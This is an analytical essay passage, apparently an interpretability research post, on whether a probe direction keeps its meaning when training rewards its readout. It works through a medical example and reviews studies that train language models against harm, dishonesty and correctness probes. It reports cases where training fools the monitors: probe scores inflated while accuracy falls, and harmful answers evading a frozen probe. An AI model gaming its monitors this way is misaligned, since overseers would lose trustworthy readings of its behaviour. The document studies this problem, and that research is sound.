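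A readout trained on labels fits the formula well. When the readout and the label disagree, training changes the readout, so the direction functions as a report, at least about the labels. When a frozen copy scores the text, the scoring stays fixed and training changes the text until it scores well. The copy's readout is still a report on the text, but within the training loop it also works rather like the shopper's list.

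When training maximises a readout, it raises the readout whenever it is low, without comparing it with anything. By Demski's formula, the readout has then stopped acquiring any meaning. Maximising a "safe" readout also doesn't turn a high value into a command to be safe. A command has the function of getting something done, and training would give the direction that function only if it favoured high readouts because safe replies followed. The new loss term rewards a high readout just as much when the reply is dangerous.

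### Whether a maximised readout still reports

There is a good case that a readout stops being a report of the facts when training rewards only a high value. Training would have raised the value in the same way whatever the facts were, so the facts no longer explain why it is high. If recent selection fixes a direction's function, and recent selection has favoured only a high readout, then what the direction once tracked is irrelevant to its current function, just as an earlier role in digesting cellulose is irrelevant to the current function of the appendix.

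However, a report usually remains a report even when it is rewarded for being favourable. If a school pays its teachers to give high marks, marks will rise whatever the pupils know. We call those marks inflated, which implies that a high mark still means good work and that these marks are inaccurate. The marks keep that meaning because universities and employers still read them the same way.

Later layers also read the direction. The term −λ(w·h) depends only on the weights that produce h, so if it is the only loss, the layers after h get no gradient and, apart from weight decay, stay as pre-training left them. They will still respond to a high readout by predicting "discharged", but now they will also do so for patients who are nowhere near discharge. On Millikan's theory, where a representation's content depends on its consumer, the high readout for these patients looks like a false representation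 that the later layers use.

One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* reached a similar conclusion without appealing to history. Suppose an observer's horse state activates in response to a cow at night, and the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse. The reader argued that, whatever the state was optimised for, the observer is mistaken because the prediction will fail. By that standard, too, the inflated readout is an error for as long as it leads to bad predictions.

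Slow switching also counts against the claim that the meaning changes, because the new loss term supplies no new samples for the direction to represent. At most, the direction loses its old content. The case that it has done so gets stronger over time, because the new term does nothing to maintain how later layers use the direction. Unless the model's other training or its users maintain that use, it persists only because nothing has disrupted it yet.

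### When the prediction loss keeps running

Developers seldom maximise a readout alone. They usually keep the original loss, or add a term that holds the model close to its original behaviour. To see what this does, let the medical model's probability for "discharged" be σ(z), where z is the readout, and keep the later layers fixed for now. Of the patients for whom the direction is on, 90% have recovered. If their notes all look alike to the earlier layers, the average slope of the combined loss in z is

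σ(z) − 0.9 − λ

and training settles where this is zero, at σ(z) = 0.9 + λ. For the patients with the direction off, it settles at σ(z) = 0.1 + λ.

| λ | P("discharged") when on | P("discharged") when off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | rises towards 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | rises towards 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 or more | rises towards 1 | rises towards 1 |

The new term pushes equally hard on both groups, so only the prediction loss keeps them apart. If the gap narrowed by accident, the prediction loss would widen it again. The modern history theory requires this kind of continuing maintenance, which also meets Schwartz's conditions. At λ = 0.05, the direction therefore keeps its old function and is naturally described as exaggerating. At λ = 0.9, the new term overwhelms the prediction loss, which can no longer maintain the gap.

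Now suppose the later layers train too. If every readout rises by 10 and the later layers learn to subtract 10, the predictions stay exactly as good and the new term falls by 10λ. The combined loss therefore falls, and another rise of 10 would lower it again unless something limits the size of the activations. The gap between "on" and "off" would still carry the same information about recovery, and the later layers would still use it. But a hospital monitor that kept its old threshold of zero would report that every patient had recovered.

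## A worked example that separates error from change of meaning

Return to the medical model as it was before any retraining. The direction is on for 450 of the 500 recovered patients and for the 50 unrecovered patients with cheerful notes. A developer now trains the model further with a reward for having the direction on, whether or not the patient has recovered. Afterwards the 1,000 patients divide like this:

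| Patients | Direction on | Direction off |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered (500) | 490 | 10 |
| Not recovered (500) | 400 | 100 |
| All (1,000) | 890 | 110 |

When the direction is on, the probability that the patient has recovered is now 490/890 = 0.55, down from 0.90. When it is off, the probability is 10/110 = 0.09, close to the old 0.10.

To get the mutual information, write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about something that has probability p. Before the new reward, the direction reduced the uncertainty about recovery from H(0.5) = 1 to H(0.9) = 0.47, so the mutual information was 0.53 bits. Now:

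H(490/890) = 0.551 × 0.861 + 0.449 × 1.154 = 0.993

H(10/110) = 0.0909 × 3.459 + 0.9091 × 0.1375 = 0.439

mutual information = 1 − (0.89 × 0.993 + 0.11 × 0.439) = 0.07 bits

Nearly all of this comes from the "off" readings. An "off" reading still removes 1 − 0.439 = 0.56 bits of uncertainty, slightly more than before, while an "on" reading removes only 0.007. So an "on" reading is now almost no evidence that a patient has recovered, but an "off" reading, though rare, is still good evidence that the patient hasn't.

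If the direction still means "recovered", it is wrong about 410 patients (400 false alarms and 10 misses), compared with 100 before. If it no longer means "recovered", there may be no errors. The figures are consistent with both descriptions. Having this many errors doesn't show that the meaning changed, because a predator detector can still represent predators when nine in ten of its alarms are false, and here only 45% are.

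The table doesn't show what the later layers do with the direction, and at least three different models could have produced it.

### Three models with the same table

In this section, we give losses in bits so we can compare them with the mutual information. The original model's loss of 0.325 becomes 0.325/0.693 = 0.47 bits. If the model gives the right answer for a patient a probability of 0.9, the loss for that patient is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is 3.322 bits.

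**Unchanged.** Suppose the later layers are as they were, so that "on" still gives "discharged" a probability of 0.9 and "off" gives it 0.1. The readout is right for 590 patients and wrong for 410, so

average loss = 0.59 × 0.152 + 0.41 × 3.322 = 1.45 bits

A model that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 1 bit, so this model would do better without the direction. There is a strong case here for calling the 400 false alarms errors, because the model confidently and wrongly predicts a discharge for each. We can again correct every readout that would be mistaken under a proposed content. If the content is "recovered", correcting all 410 mistaken readouts lowers the loss to 0.15 bits. If it is "recovered, or one of the 400 who now turn the direction on", only the 10 misses need correcting. Correcting them barely lowers the loss, to 0.6 × 0.152 + 0.4 × 3.322 = 1.42 bits.

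Harding's tests agree about misrepresentation. For one of the 400 patients, turning the direction off cuts the loss from 3.32 to 0.15. But the test for use can mislead when it is applied to the average loss. An ablation that left the model answering 0.5 for everyone would improve the average from 1.45 to 1, so a researcher who looked only at that figure might conclude that the model wasn't using the direction, even though its predictions depend only on that direction. Harding applies the definition to one input at a time, and for the 590 patients with correct readouts, the ablation does make the output worse, raising the loss from 0.15 to 1.

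**Recalibrated.** Now suppose that the later layers trained too, and learned how little "on" is worth. They give "discharged" a probability of 0.55 when the direction is on and 0.09 when it is off. The four groups in the table contribute

0.49 × 0.861 + 0.40 × 1.154 + 0.01 × 3.459 + 0.10 × 0.138 = 0.93 bits

This equals 1 − 0.07, as it must when the predictions match the true frequencies.

A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* counted a confident but failed prediction of a horse as an error, but treated hedged predictions differently. If the horse state leads the observer to expect brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, the state may mean "horse, or cow at night". By this rule, the direction misrepresents 400 patients in the unchanged model, but its meaning has widened in the recalibrated model.

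The original model's 0.9 was also a hedge, which is a problem for the rule. If a well-calibrated hedge shows that a state has a disjunctive meaning, then the direction never meant "recovered", and the 50 cheerful notes were never errors. Alternatively, the content could itself be a probability, so that "on" used to mean "90% likely to have recovered" and now means "55% likely". This view is coherent, but it implies that no single patient's outcome can make a reading false.

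The correction test still favours "recovered" in the recalibrated model, though by a smaller margin. Correcting all 410 readouts gives 0.5 × 0.861 + 0.5 × 0.138 = 0.50 bits, while "recovered, or one of the 400" gives 0.91 bits.

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) also discusses a biological model of this situation, in which males advertise their quality to females with a display that is a burden to produce. High-quality males always display and low-quality males sometimes do. In one stable arrangement, half of the displays come from low-quality males, and females accept a displaying male half of the time. The display doesn't rule out either quality, so on Skyrms's account it has no definite content. The paper defines a second kind of content, functional content, as the condition that helps keep the signal in use because both sides then do better than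 they would without signals. Here that condition is high quality, so the display means "high quality" and is false whenever a low-quality male produces it.

The new reward sets up a similar conflict inside the network. It is higher when the direction is "on", whatever the patient's condition, just as a low-quality male always gains from acceptance. The later layers benefit from "on" only if the patient has recovered. Their loss is 1 bit without the direction, while with "on" it is 0.86 bits if the patient has recovered and 1.15 if not. So the functional content of "on" is "recovered", and it is false 400 times. However, functional content exists only once selection has brought the system to an equilibrium. The recalibrated model meets this condition if its training has settled, but the unchanged model doesn't, assuming its later layers could still lower the loss by adjusting. The definition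 therefore doesn't apply to the model in which the errors look most obvious.

**Idle.** In the last of the three, the later layers no longer use the direction and instead get their information about recovery from another state that is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients. The loss is back to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, and turning the old direction on or off has no effect. The direction still carries 0.07 bits about recovery, but a signal has no functional content if the response to it is the same whatever its value. The direction has therefore lost its content on the role account too. We could also say that the model's representation of recovery is as good as ever and has moved. Both statements are true, because the first is about w itself and the second is about whatever now does the job that w used to do.

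### When the patients change

Now suppose the model also gives doctors advice about care, and the training can't alter the direction or the layers that read it. The direction is on more often for patients who recover, so advice that works earns more reward. Of the next 1,000 patients, 900 recover. The direction is on for 0.9 × 900 = 810 of them and for 0.1 × 100 = 10 of the others, so it is right in 810 of the 820 cases where it is on.

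| Patients | Direction on | Direction off |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered (900) | 810 | 90 |
| Not recovered (100) | 10 | 90 |

It misses 10% of recovered patients and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others, exactly as it did originally. Yet the mutual information has fallen by more than half:

H(0.9) = 0.469

H(810/820) = 0.988 × 0.018 + 0.0122 × 6.358 = 0.095

H(90/180) = 1

mutual information = 0.469 − (0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1) = 0.21 bits

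Only the mix of cases has changed, as it did for the harm direction when harmful texts became rare. When 90% of patients recover, even a perfect direction could carry only 0.469 bits, so the drop from 0.53 to 0.21 does not mean that the direction has drifted away from recovery. Dividing by the maximum narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since 0.21/0.469 is 0.45 and the original figure was 0.53.

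Other statistics go wrong in different ways. Skyrms's measure of what "on" says about recovery gives log₂(0.988/0.9) = 0.13 bits here and log₂(0.551/0.5) = 0.14 bits after the reward spoiled the direction. It scores a reading that is wrong 10 times in 820 about the same as one that is wrong 400 times in 890. (The second entry in Skyrms's list, for "not recovered", does separate them, at −3.04 and −0.15.)

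The direction now looks worse by mutual information but much better by probe loss, which has fallen from 0.47 bits to 0.26. Harding counts a probe as successful when its loss is below some threshold, and notes that the amount of information this guarantees depends on how uncertain the property was to begin with. Here, a probe that ignored the activations and gave every patient a 0.9 probability of recovery would have a loss of 0.469 bits, the same as the direction achieved in the original model. If the developer had set the threshold just above that figure, this probe would pass.

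The simplest remedy is to compare the two error rates separately. Both are 10% in this case, but they were 2% and 80% after the reward spoiled the direction. Equivalently, the developer can reweight the patients so that half have recovered, which restores 0.53 bits here and leaves the spoiled direction at 0.07 bits. Either method corrects for a change in how many patients recover, but not for a change in how doctors write, such as the difference in cheerful notes between hospitals.

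### The verdicts

In the table below, "error" means that the direction still represents recovery but is wrong about 410 patients. "Same" means that its content and error rates are unchanged. "None" means that it no longer has any content.

| Account | Unchanged | Recalibrated | Idle | More recoveries | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting correlation | Changed: a wider content now fits better | Changed, for the same reason | Changed, for the same reason | Same: each kind of patient gets the same response | Which patients we count and which descriptions we allow |
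| Any positive correlation | Error: "on" still makes recovery likelier (0.55, up from 0.50) | Error, for the same reason | Error, for the same reason | Same (0.99, up from 0.90) | Which patients we count |
| Role in prediction | Error: only recovery makes the predictions right | Error, unless "on" means "55% likely" | None: no prediction depends on it | Same | Which consumers count, and whether content can be a probability |
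| Functional content | Silent: training hasn't settled | Error | None | Silent until the later layers adjust to the new rates | Whether training has settled |
| History, original training only | Error | Error | Error: a disused part keeps its function | Same | When learning ended |
| History, recent selection only | None, if only the reward has acted recently | Error: the prediction loss still maintains the link | None eventually, as with the appendix | Same | How recent |
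| Future learning | Error | Error | Silent: nothing would revise it | Same | Which training comes next |
| Purpose of use | Error, if people use the model to predict discharges | Error, on the same condition | None, unless a monitor reads it | Same | Whose purpose |

The two correlational rows give different answers. The wider content in the first row, "recovered, or one of the 400", is true of 900 patients. The direction is on for 890 of them and for nobody else, so the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.11 × 0.439 = 0.42 bits, six times the figure for recovery. If the best fit determines content, the reward changed the meaning. But a correlational theory needn't require the best fit. Sober, Shapiro and Roche argue in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated, then misrepresentation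 is obviously possible. On that view, the direction still means "recovered" in every column.

The direction therefore keeps its content even when its correlation with recovery is very weak. If it were on for 490 recovered patients and 489 others, the probability of recovery given "on" would be 0.5005, which is still a positive correlation. One more false alarm would remove both the correlation and the content. Many other contents also correlate positively with the direction, so the account needs a way to select one. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead to a belief in X instead of "X or Y", but this appeal to selection brings in part of the history account.

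Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, repairs the correlational account in another way. For Skyrms, a signal has definite content only if it reduces the probability of some state to zero. The signal then never occurs in that state, so it can never be false. Birch suggests that a signal's content is instead the information it would carry at the nearest "separating equilibrium", a stable arrangement in which each state of the world has its own signal. We would have to change 410 readouts for the direction to be on for exactly the recovered patients, and 590 for it to be on for exactly the unrecovered ones. The first arrangement is nearer, so "on" still means "recovered" and is false 400 times.

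But this result depends on how we divide up the patients. If the two states are "recovered, or one of the 400" and "anyone else", only 10 readouts need to change, and "on" is never false. Birch calls this the partition problem, says that every information-based account has it, and offers no solution. The theory therefore still faces the disjunction problem, although it otherwise handles error well.

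In the row for recent selection, the case for the old content may be stronger in the recalibrated model than in the unchanged one, even though the recalibrated model's later layers now treat "on" as hardly better than a coin toss. Those layers learned to do so from the prediction loss, which kept the connection because it still helps a little (0.93 bits, compared with 1). That is recent selection for tracking recovery, or at least for tracking the next line. In the unchanged model, there may have been no recent selection to maintain the connection.

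The row for future learning comes from *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022). Buckner's daughter, aged three, saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past doesn't show that her concept excluded tigers. Buckner thinks the concept already meant *cat*, because learning from such mistakes would reliably teach her the difference. On this theory, a state's content is whatever the state would indicate better if error-correcting learning revised it.

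If the medical model went back to training on prediction alone, the 400 false alarms would produce large errors, and training would push their readouts back down. So on Buckner's theory, the direction still means "recovered". If the reward for "on" continued instead, the direction would end up on for everybody and indicate nothing. Buckner has a good reason to ignore that possibility, because the theory concerns learning from failed predictions and the reward doesn't compare the readout with anything. The theory fits a deployed model less well, because Buckner wrote it for animals that keep learning throughout their lives, and a deployed model's fixed weights never get the revision that is supposed to determine their content. Considering future training also doesn't settle whether the direction represents recovery or the word "discharged", since the prediction errors would come from the text.

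The accounts differ even more if the reward eventually turns the direction on for all 1,000 patients. The mutual information is then zero, so the direction has no content in either correlational row. With the later layers unchanged, the model gives everyone a 0.9 probability of "discharged", and the loss is 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.74 bits. On the role account, the direction now misrepresents all the unrecovered patients in the same way. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that such cases are a serious problem for theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. On this argument, our colour experiences may always be wrong because nothing really has the colours we see, and a theory of content ought to allow for that. The medical example supports this requirement, since the later layers would still predict discharge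 for patients who are ill. It also shows that a theory can meet the requirement by basing content on a state's effects, at least while the later layers stay the same.

### Which verdict matters for which purpose

A hospital that uses the direction's "off" reading to find people who are still ill can mostly ignore these disagreements. It can put the unchanged, recalibrated and idle models in the same column, because it gets the same numbers from all three.

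| | Original | After the reward | More recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Off" readings | 500 | 110 | 180 |
| Of these, patients still ill | 450 (90%) | 100 (91%) | 90 (50%) |
| Share of all ill patients found | 90% | 20% | 90% |

After the reward, an "off" is as reliable as before, but the monitor misses 400 of the 500 ill patients. When more patients recover, it detects the same share of ill patients as before, but half of its flags are false. The hospital needs these rates, measured on its own patients, whether we describe the 400 as errors or as correct readings of some new content.

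A monitor can also be used to show what the model's own predictions are based on. For that purpose, the role account matters and the idle direction fails completely. If the state that replaced it is on for 500 patients, as the direction originally was, the two must disagree about at least 890 − 500 = 390 patients. The monitor would report "recovered" for those patients while the model predicted that they would stay.

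Steering depends on how much switching the direction from off to on changes the model's output. This switch raises the probability of "discharged" by 0.80 in the unchanged model, by 0.46 in the recalibrated model and not at all in the idle one. The increase is also 0.80 in the case where more patients recover, because nothing inside that model has changed. Steering therefore works exactly as well in the unchanged model as it did before the reward, although an observer can now infer almost nothing about the patient from seeing the direction on. A developer who has only steered with a direction has not tested whether it can be trusted as a monitor.

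Using the readout as a goal is where the difference between error and change of meaning matters most. The number of "on" readings is the hit rate times the number of recovered patients, plus the false-alarm rate times the number of unrecovered ones:

original: 0.90 × 500 + 0.10 × 500 = 500

after the reward spoiled the direction: 0.98 × 500 + 0.80 × 500 = 890

after better advice: 0.90 × 900 + 0.10 × 100 = 820

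The first increase comes entirely from the rates and the second entirely from the patients. The reward is higher in the case where nobody got better. If "on" means whatever fits it best, the developer has no grounds for calling 890 the worse result, because the readings are accurate under their new meaning. To say that training missed its target, the developer has to keep the meaning fixed at "recovered". The reward's purpose is enough to fix that meaning, whatever the direction's history or role in the model.

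To tell the two cases apart, we need a record of which patients recovered, kept where the training can't influence it. The record can be small, because among 100 patients for whom the direction is on, about 45 would still be ill in the first case and about 1 in the second.

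## Experiments in which a readout was put into the loss

Four studies published between October 2025 and September 2026 trained a language model on a probe's readout. All four measured whether the training improved the model's behaviour, and most also measured whether a probe could still detect the bad behaviour afterwards. None was designed to test a theory of content, but their measurements are relevant to all three accounts.

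All four score probes by AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher readout to a random example with the property than to a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ties count as half, so the original direction in the medical notes has an AUC for recovery of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The same calculation gives an AUC of 0.59 after the reward for "on" degraded the direction, and 0.90 again when more patients recovered. AUC doesn't depend on how common the property is, so it is better than mutual information for comparing a probe before and after training. But it doesn't depend on a threshold either, so it stays the same under a uniform shift in readouts, which can make a monitor with a fixed threshold fail.

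### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion weights, to make fewer unsupported claims, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's answers and another to flag the unsupported ones, using labels from an outside grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and two further probes scored the retractions and corrections. These scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the model they read.

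After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer unsupported claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model on its own, which averaged 15.8 unsupported claims per answer instead of 17.5 while making about as many claims in total. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into each answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the claims that Gemma fixed or withdrew. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the original model's own corrections already reduced unsupported claims by about 25% through their effect on later text. Much of the 58% reduction is therefore not evidence that training changed the model's internal states.

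The flagging probe provides a direct test of whether an old readout still correlates with what it did before. Its score was never part of the reward, and it kept the same weights and threshold throughout. The detailed results imply that it caught 62% of the unsupported claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, with about 1.2 and 1.3 false alarms per answer. By the correlational account, its content hasn't changed. (The labels and the evaluation both came from Gemini, so strictly the correlation is with Gemini's verdicts, although the researchers checked over 500 examples by hand.)

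To test the two scoring probes, Prasad and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one. When the probes read the frozen copy, the chosen responses corrected 22.7% of the unsupported claims and properly retracted 32.7%. When they read the trained model, the figures were 22.9% and 32.4%. The researchers conclude that the probes work equally well on either model. This test isn't very demanding, because selection raised the combined rate of corrections and retractions only from 52% to 55%. If the probes had stopped working, the combined rate would hardly have changed, though the share of corrections might have dropped noticeably, since selection had raised it from 16.5%.

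It is less clear whether the trained model uses the states that the probes read. When the flagging probe wrongly flagged a supported claim, the original model kept the claim about 37% of the time, but the trained model never did. Later layers may have come to rely on the state that the probe reads, since that state also marks these claims as unsupported. But the model got no reward for maintaining a claim, so it may simply have learned to back down whenever it was asked. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the state and checking whether the model's choice changes, which the study did not do.

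### Old probes and fresh ones

Wehner and Fritz used a smaller model, a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They asked it to reply to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. Each probe was a linear classifier trained on activations from 500 replies.

In their first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic of each five. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic. For comparison, they ran the same training with the text classifier picking the replies. Afterwards they tested the probes used in training, old probes not used in training, and new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

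| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, other old probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic, so training with one probe reduced toxicity nearly as much as training with the classifier. It also left toxicity easier to detect: fresh probes scored 0.926 after training with the probe and 0.770 after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had to preserve the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. However, they ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

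A linear probe can recover more from the classifier-trained model than the fresh probe's 0.770, since the old probes are also linear and scored 0.866. A fresh probe's score is only a lower limit on how decodable a property is, and this probe may have had too few toxic replies to learn from, because the trained model wrote fewer of them.

In the second experiment, the model learned to predict toxic comments, and the loss added a penalty for a high toxicity readout from the model's own activations. Without the penalty, toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%, and with it they rose to 35%. The penalised probe still had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for old probes in the run without a penalty. Fresh probes scored 0.973 and 0.958. The old direction therefore kept nearly all of its correlation with toxicity despite the penalty, which made toxic replies only slightly less frequent.

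High AUCs for old and fresh probes don't show that both found the same direction. Researchers usually compare the directions by taking the cosine between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Before any of this training, Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different sets of replies from the same model, and the average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. If a fresh probe after training points 76 degrees away from the old one, the developer can't conclude that the representation has moved, because two probes of an unchanged model can differ by as much.

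If a fresh probe succeeds, the network still encodes the property somewhere the probe can reach. To learn whether the old direction still encodes it, we must apply the old w to the new activations. Neither test shows whether later layers use the property, and Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't determine whether preference training removed the toxic processing or left it in place while the replies became polite.

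### Refitting the probe during training

In the September 2026 study *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues penalised high readouts of harm in the text a model wrote. One model was a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful.

The researchers compared three ways of treating the probe. They kept it frozen, continued to fit it to the changing model after each step, or discarded it and trained a new one each time. An AI judge then scored the model's answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. For a single linear probe, the results were:

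| Probe during training | Harmfulness of answers | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously refitted | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Replaced at each step | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The frozen probe's loss fell to zero, but many of the answers remained harmful. The other two treatments improved the answers much more. Yet a fresh probe's AUC is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which model learned to behave better. This is probably because Libon and colleagues calculated the AUC on passages from an existing dataset. It measures whether the activations distinguish harmful passages from harmless ones when the model reads them, and a model whose activations do so could still write either kind.

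Whether the frozen probe's low readouts on harmful answers are errors depends on what fixes the direction's content. The two kinds of text remained separable after training, so if any positive correlation is enough for content, the direction still represents harm and the readouts are errors. On the history account, the answer depends on whether the new reward for low readouts has displaced the earlier training that gave the direction its function. On the role account, it depends on what the later layers now do with the direction, which nobody measured.

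Refitting the probe during training changes what the training selects for. The researchers fitted the probe to examples labelled harmful or harmless, and refitting keeps those labels relevant throughout training. If someone reversed the labels halfway through, a refitted probe would start to penalise harmless text, while a frozen one would carry on as before. The procedure as a whole therefore selects for text that resembles the examples labelled harmless, but it doesn't necessarily give any one direction the function of tracking harm. The refitted probe turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the direction the loss used at the end had played little or no part in it at the beginning. To use that angle as a measure of how far the model's representation had moved, we would also need to know the angle between two probes fitted to the unchanged model.

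Libon and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, against dishonesty probes. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure and checks whether its answer contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with linear probes, and to as much as 75% with several probes used together. Fresh probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used to train the probes, in which models lie on instruction. On the MASK prompts, the AUC was only 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards. The claim that dishonesty remains decodable therefore holds for lying on instruction but is doubtful for the kind of dishonesty that the training was shown to reduce. These results illustrate a problem for any correlational account, which is how to decide which data count.

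In the harm training, however, at most 1% of the answers at the checkpoints selected for analysis were explicit refusals. Others changed the subject to something benign, or looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share were broken text. The improvement also seems to have been easy to undo, since further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised one model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama model stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode a small update.

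### The bomb and the dish

In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb. The Llama model without refusals complies. After training with refitted probes, it explains that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas.

A request for a bomb used to lead to a high harm readout and now leads to a low one. The loss scored only the text that the model wrote, and this text is now a recipe, so a low readout is correct under the old meaning of "harmful". We don't need a new meaning to explain the change. As in the medical case, where better advice led more patients to recover, the measure may have stayed the same while the thing it measured changed.

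It is uncertain how the model now represents the request. Its internal states may represent it as a question about food. In that case, the harm direction could have kept its meaning, and the mistake would be in how the model interprets the word "bomb". Or the states may still represent it as a request for a weapon, and training may have changed only what the model writes next. In that case, none of the states need be wrong.

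Libon and colleagues applied a fresh probe, word by word, to a similar answer that turned the request into a dessert recipe. The readout was low on average but highest on the word "bomb", and they take this to show that the harmful concept is still detectable. I think it would be hasty, however, to infer that the model still recognises a dangerous request.

The word "bomb" appears mostly in violent contexts, so a probe might score it highly whatever it means in the sentence. Running the same probe on a sentence about bath bombs would show how much of the score comes from the word alone.

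When asked how to evade taxes, a trained model gave tips for paying less tax legally, and when asked for a message harassing a colleague, it wrote a friendly one. These answers are more informative than the previous one because neither request contains an ambiguous word that could explain the change. The simplest description of all three cases is that training taught the model to write something harmless that resembles what the user asked for. This slightly favours the view that training didn't change how the model interprets the request, but the study didn't measure the harm readout on the request itself, before the answer begins.

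A causal test of the trained Llama model would help more. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the direction that produces refusals. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of harm. The test would be to lower the harmfulness direction while the trained model reads the bomb request. If the recipe disappeared, the direction would still be helping to produce the harmless answer. If the recipe stayed, the model might be producing it some other way.

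### Steering before and after

Only one of the four studies intervened on the same direction before and after rewarding its readout. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a Stanford student project on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. The model had to combine three or four numbers into an equation that gives a target number. A program can check each answer exactly, so the researchers had the kind of independent record that was needed in the medical example.

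They first trained the model with the checker as its reward. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the model's reasoning could then predict whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy by 12 percentage points.

Next they replaced the checker's reward with the probe's estimate that the answer was correct. Over 100 steps, the average estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Even if every correct answer had an estimate of 1, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.98. The estimate was now almost useless as a probability that an answer was right. The study doesn't give the old probe's AUC after this training, so right answers could still have scored slightly higher than wrong ones.

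Yeung and Ramaswamy steered the model at the end of its reasoning, both before and after this training. They steered along the probe's direction and, for comparison, along random directions. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Steering strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random | After: probe direction | After: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
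| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | 0.253 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.253 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.175 | 0.227 |

Before the probe was added to the reward, its direction did no better than random directions, with differences between −0.07 and +0.02. Afterwards, at strength 1, it beat them by 0.08. A second direction that also predicted correctness, but that the reward didn't target, had no such advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that rewarding the readout gave the probe's direction some causal influence.

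If this is right, it matters a good deal for the role account, because it would mean that a concept loss gave a direction a role it previously lacked. But the evidence is weak. Most of the 0.08 difference comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 0.237 to 0.170, while the probe's direction raised it only to 0.253. If the second test used about as many starting points as the first, which had 97, and we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.06. At strength 2 the difference had the opposite sign. Accuracy without steering also varied between experiments on the same trained model, from 0.237 to 0.278. The researchers ran the test on one small model and one type of problem.

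Another difficulty is that steering could leave accuracy unchanged even if the later layers used the state constantly. A state that represents "this answer is correct" might make a model stop checking and commit to its answer without making the answer any better, just as turning on the recovery direction makes the medical model predict "discharged" without curing the patient. The first result therefore shows that the direction doesn't control accuracy, but it doesn't show that the direction has no role.

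Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried multiplying the probe's estimate by the checker's score, so that a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward, however high the probe's estimate. Accuracy didn't collapse. It was about 3 points higher than with the checker alone, though that gain wasn't statistically significant in their more cautious analysis. So a readout can be part of the reward without ruining the model's behaviour, provided that something else in the reward depends on the facts.

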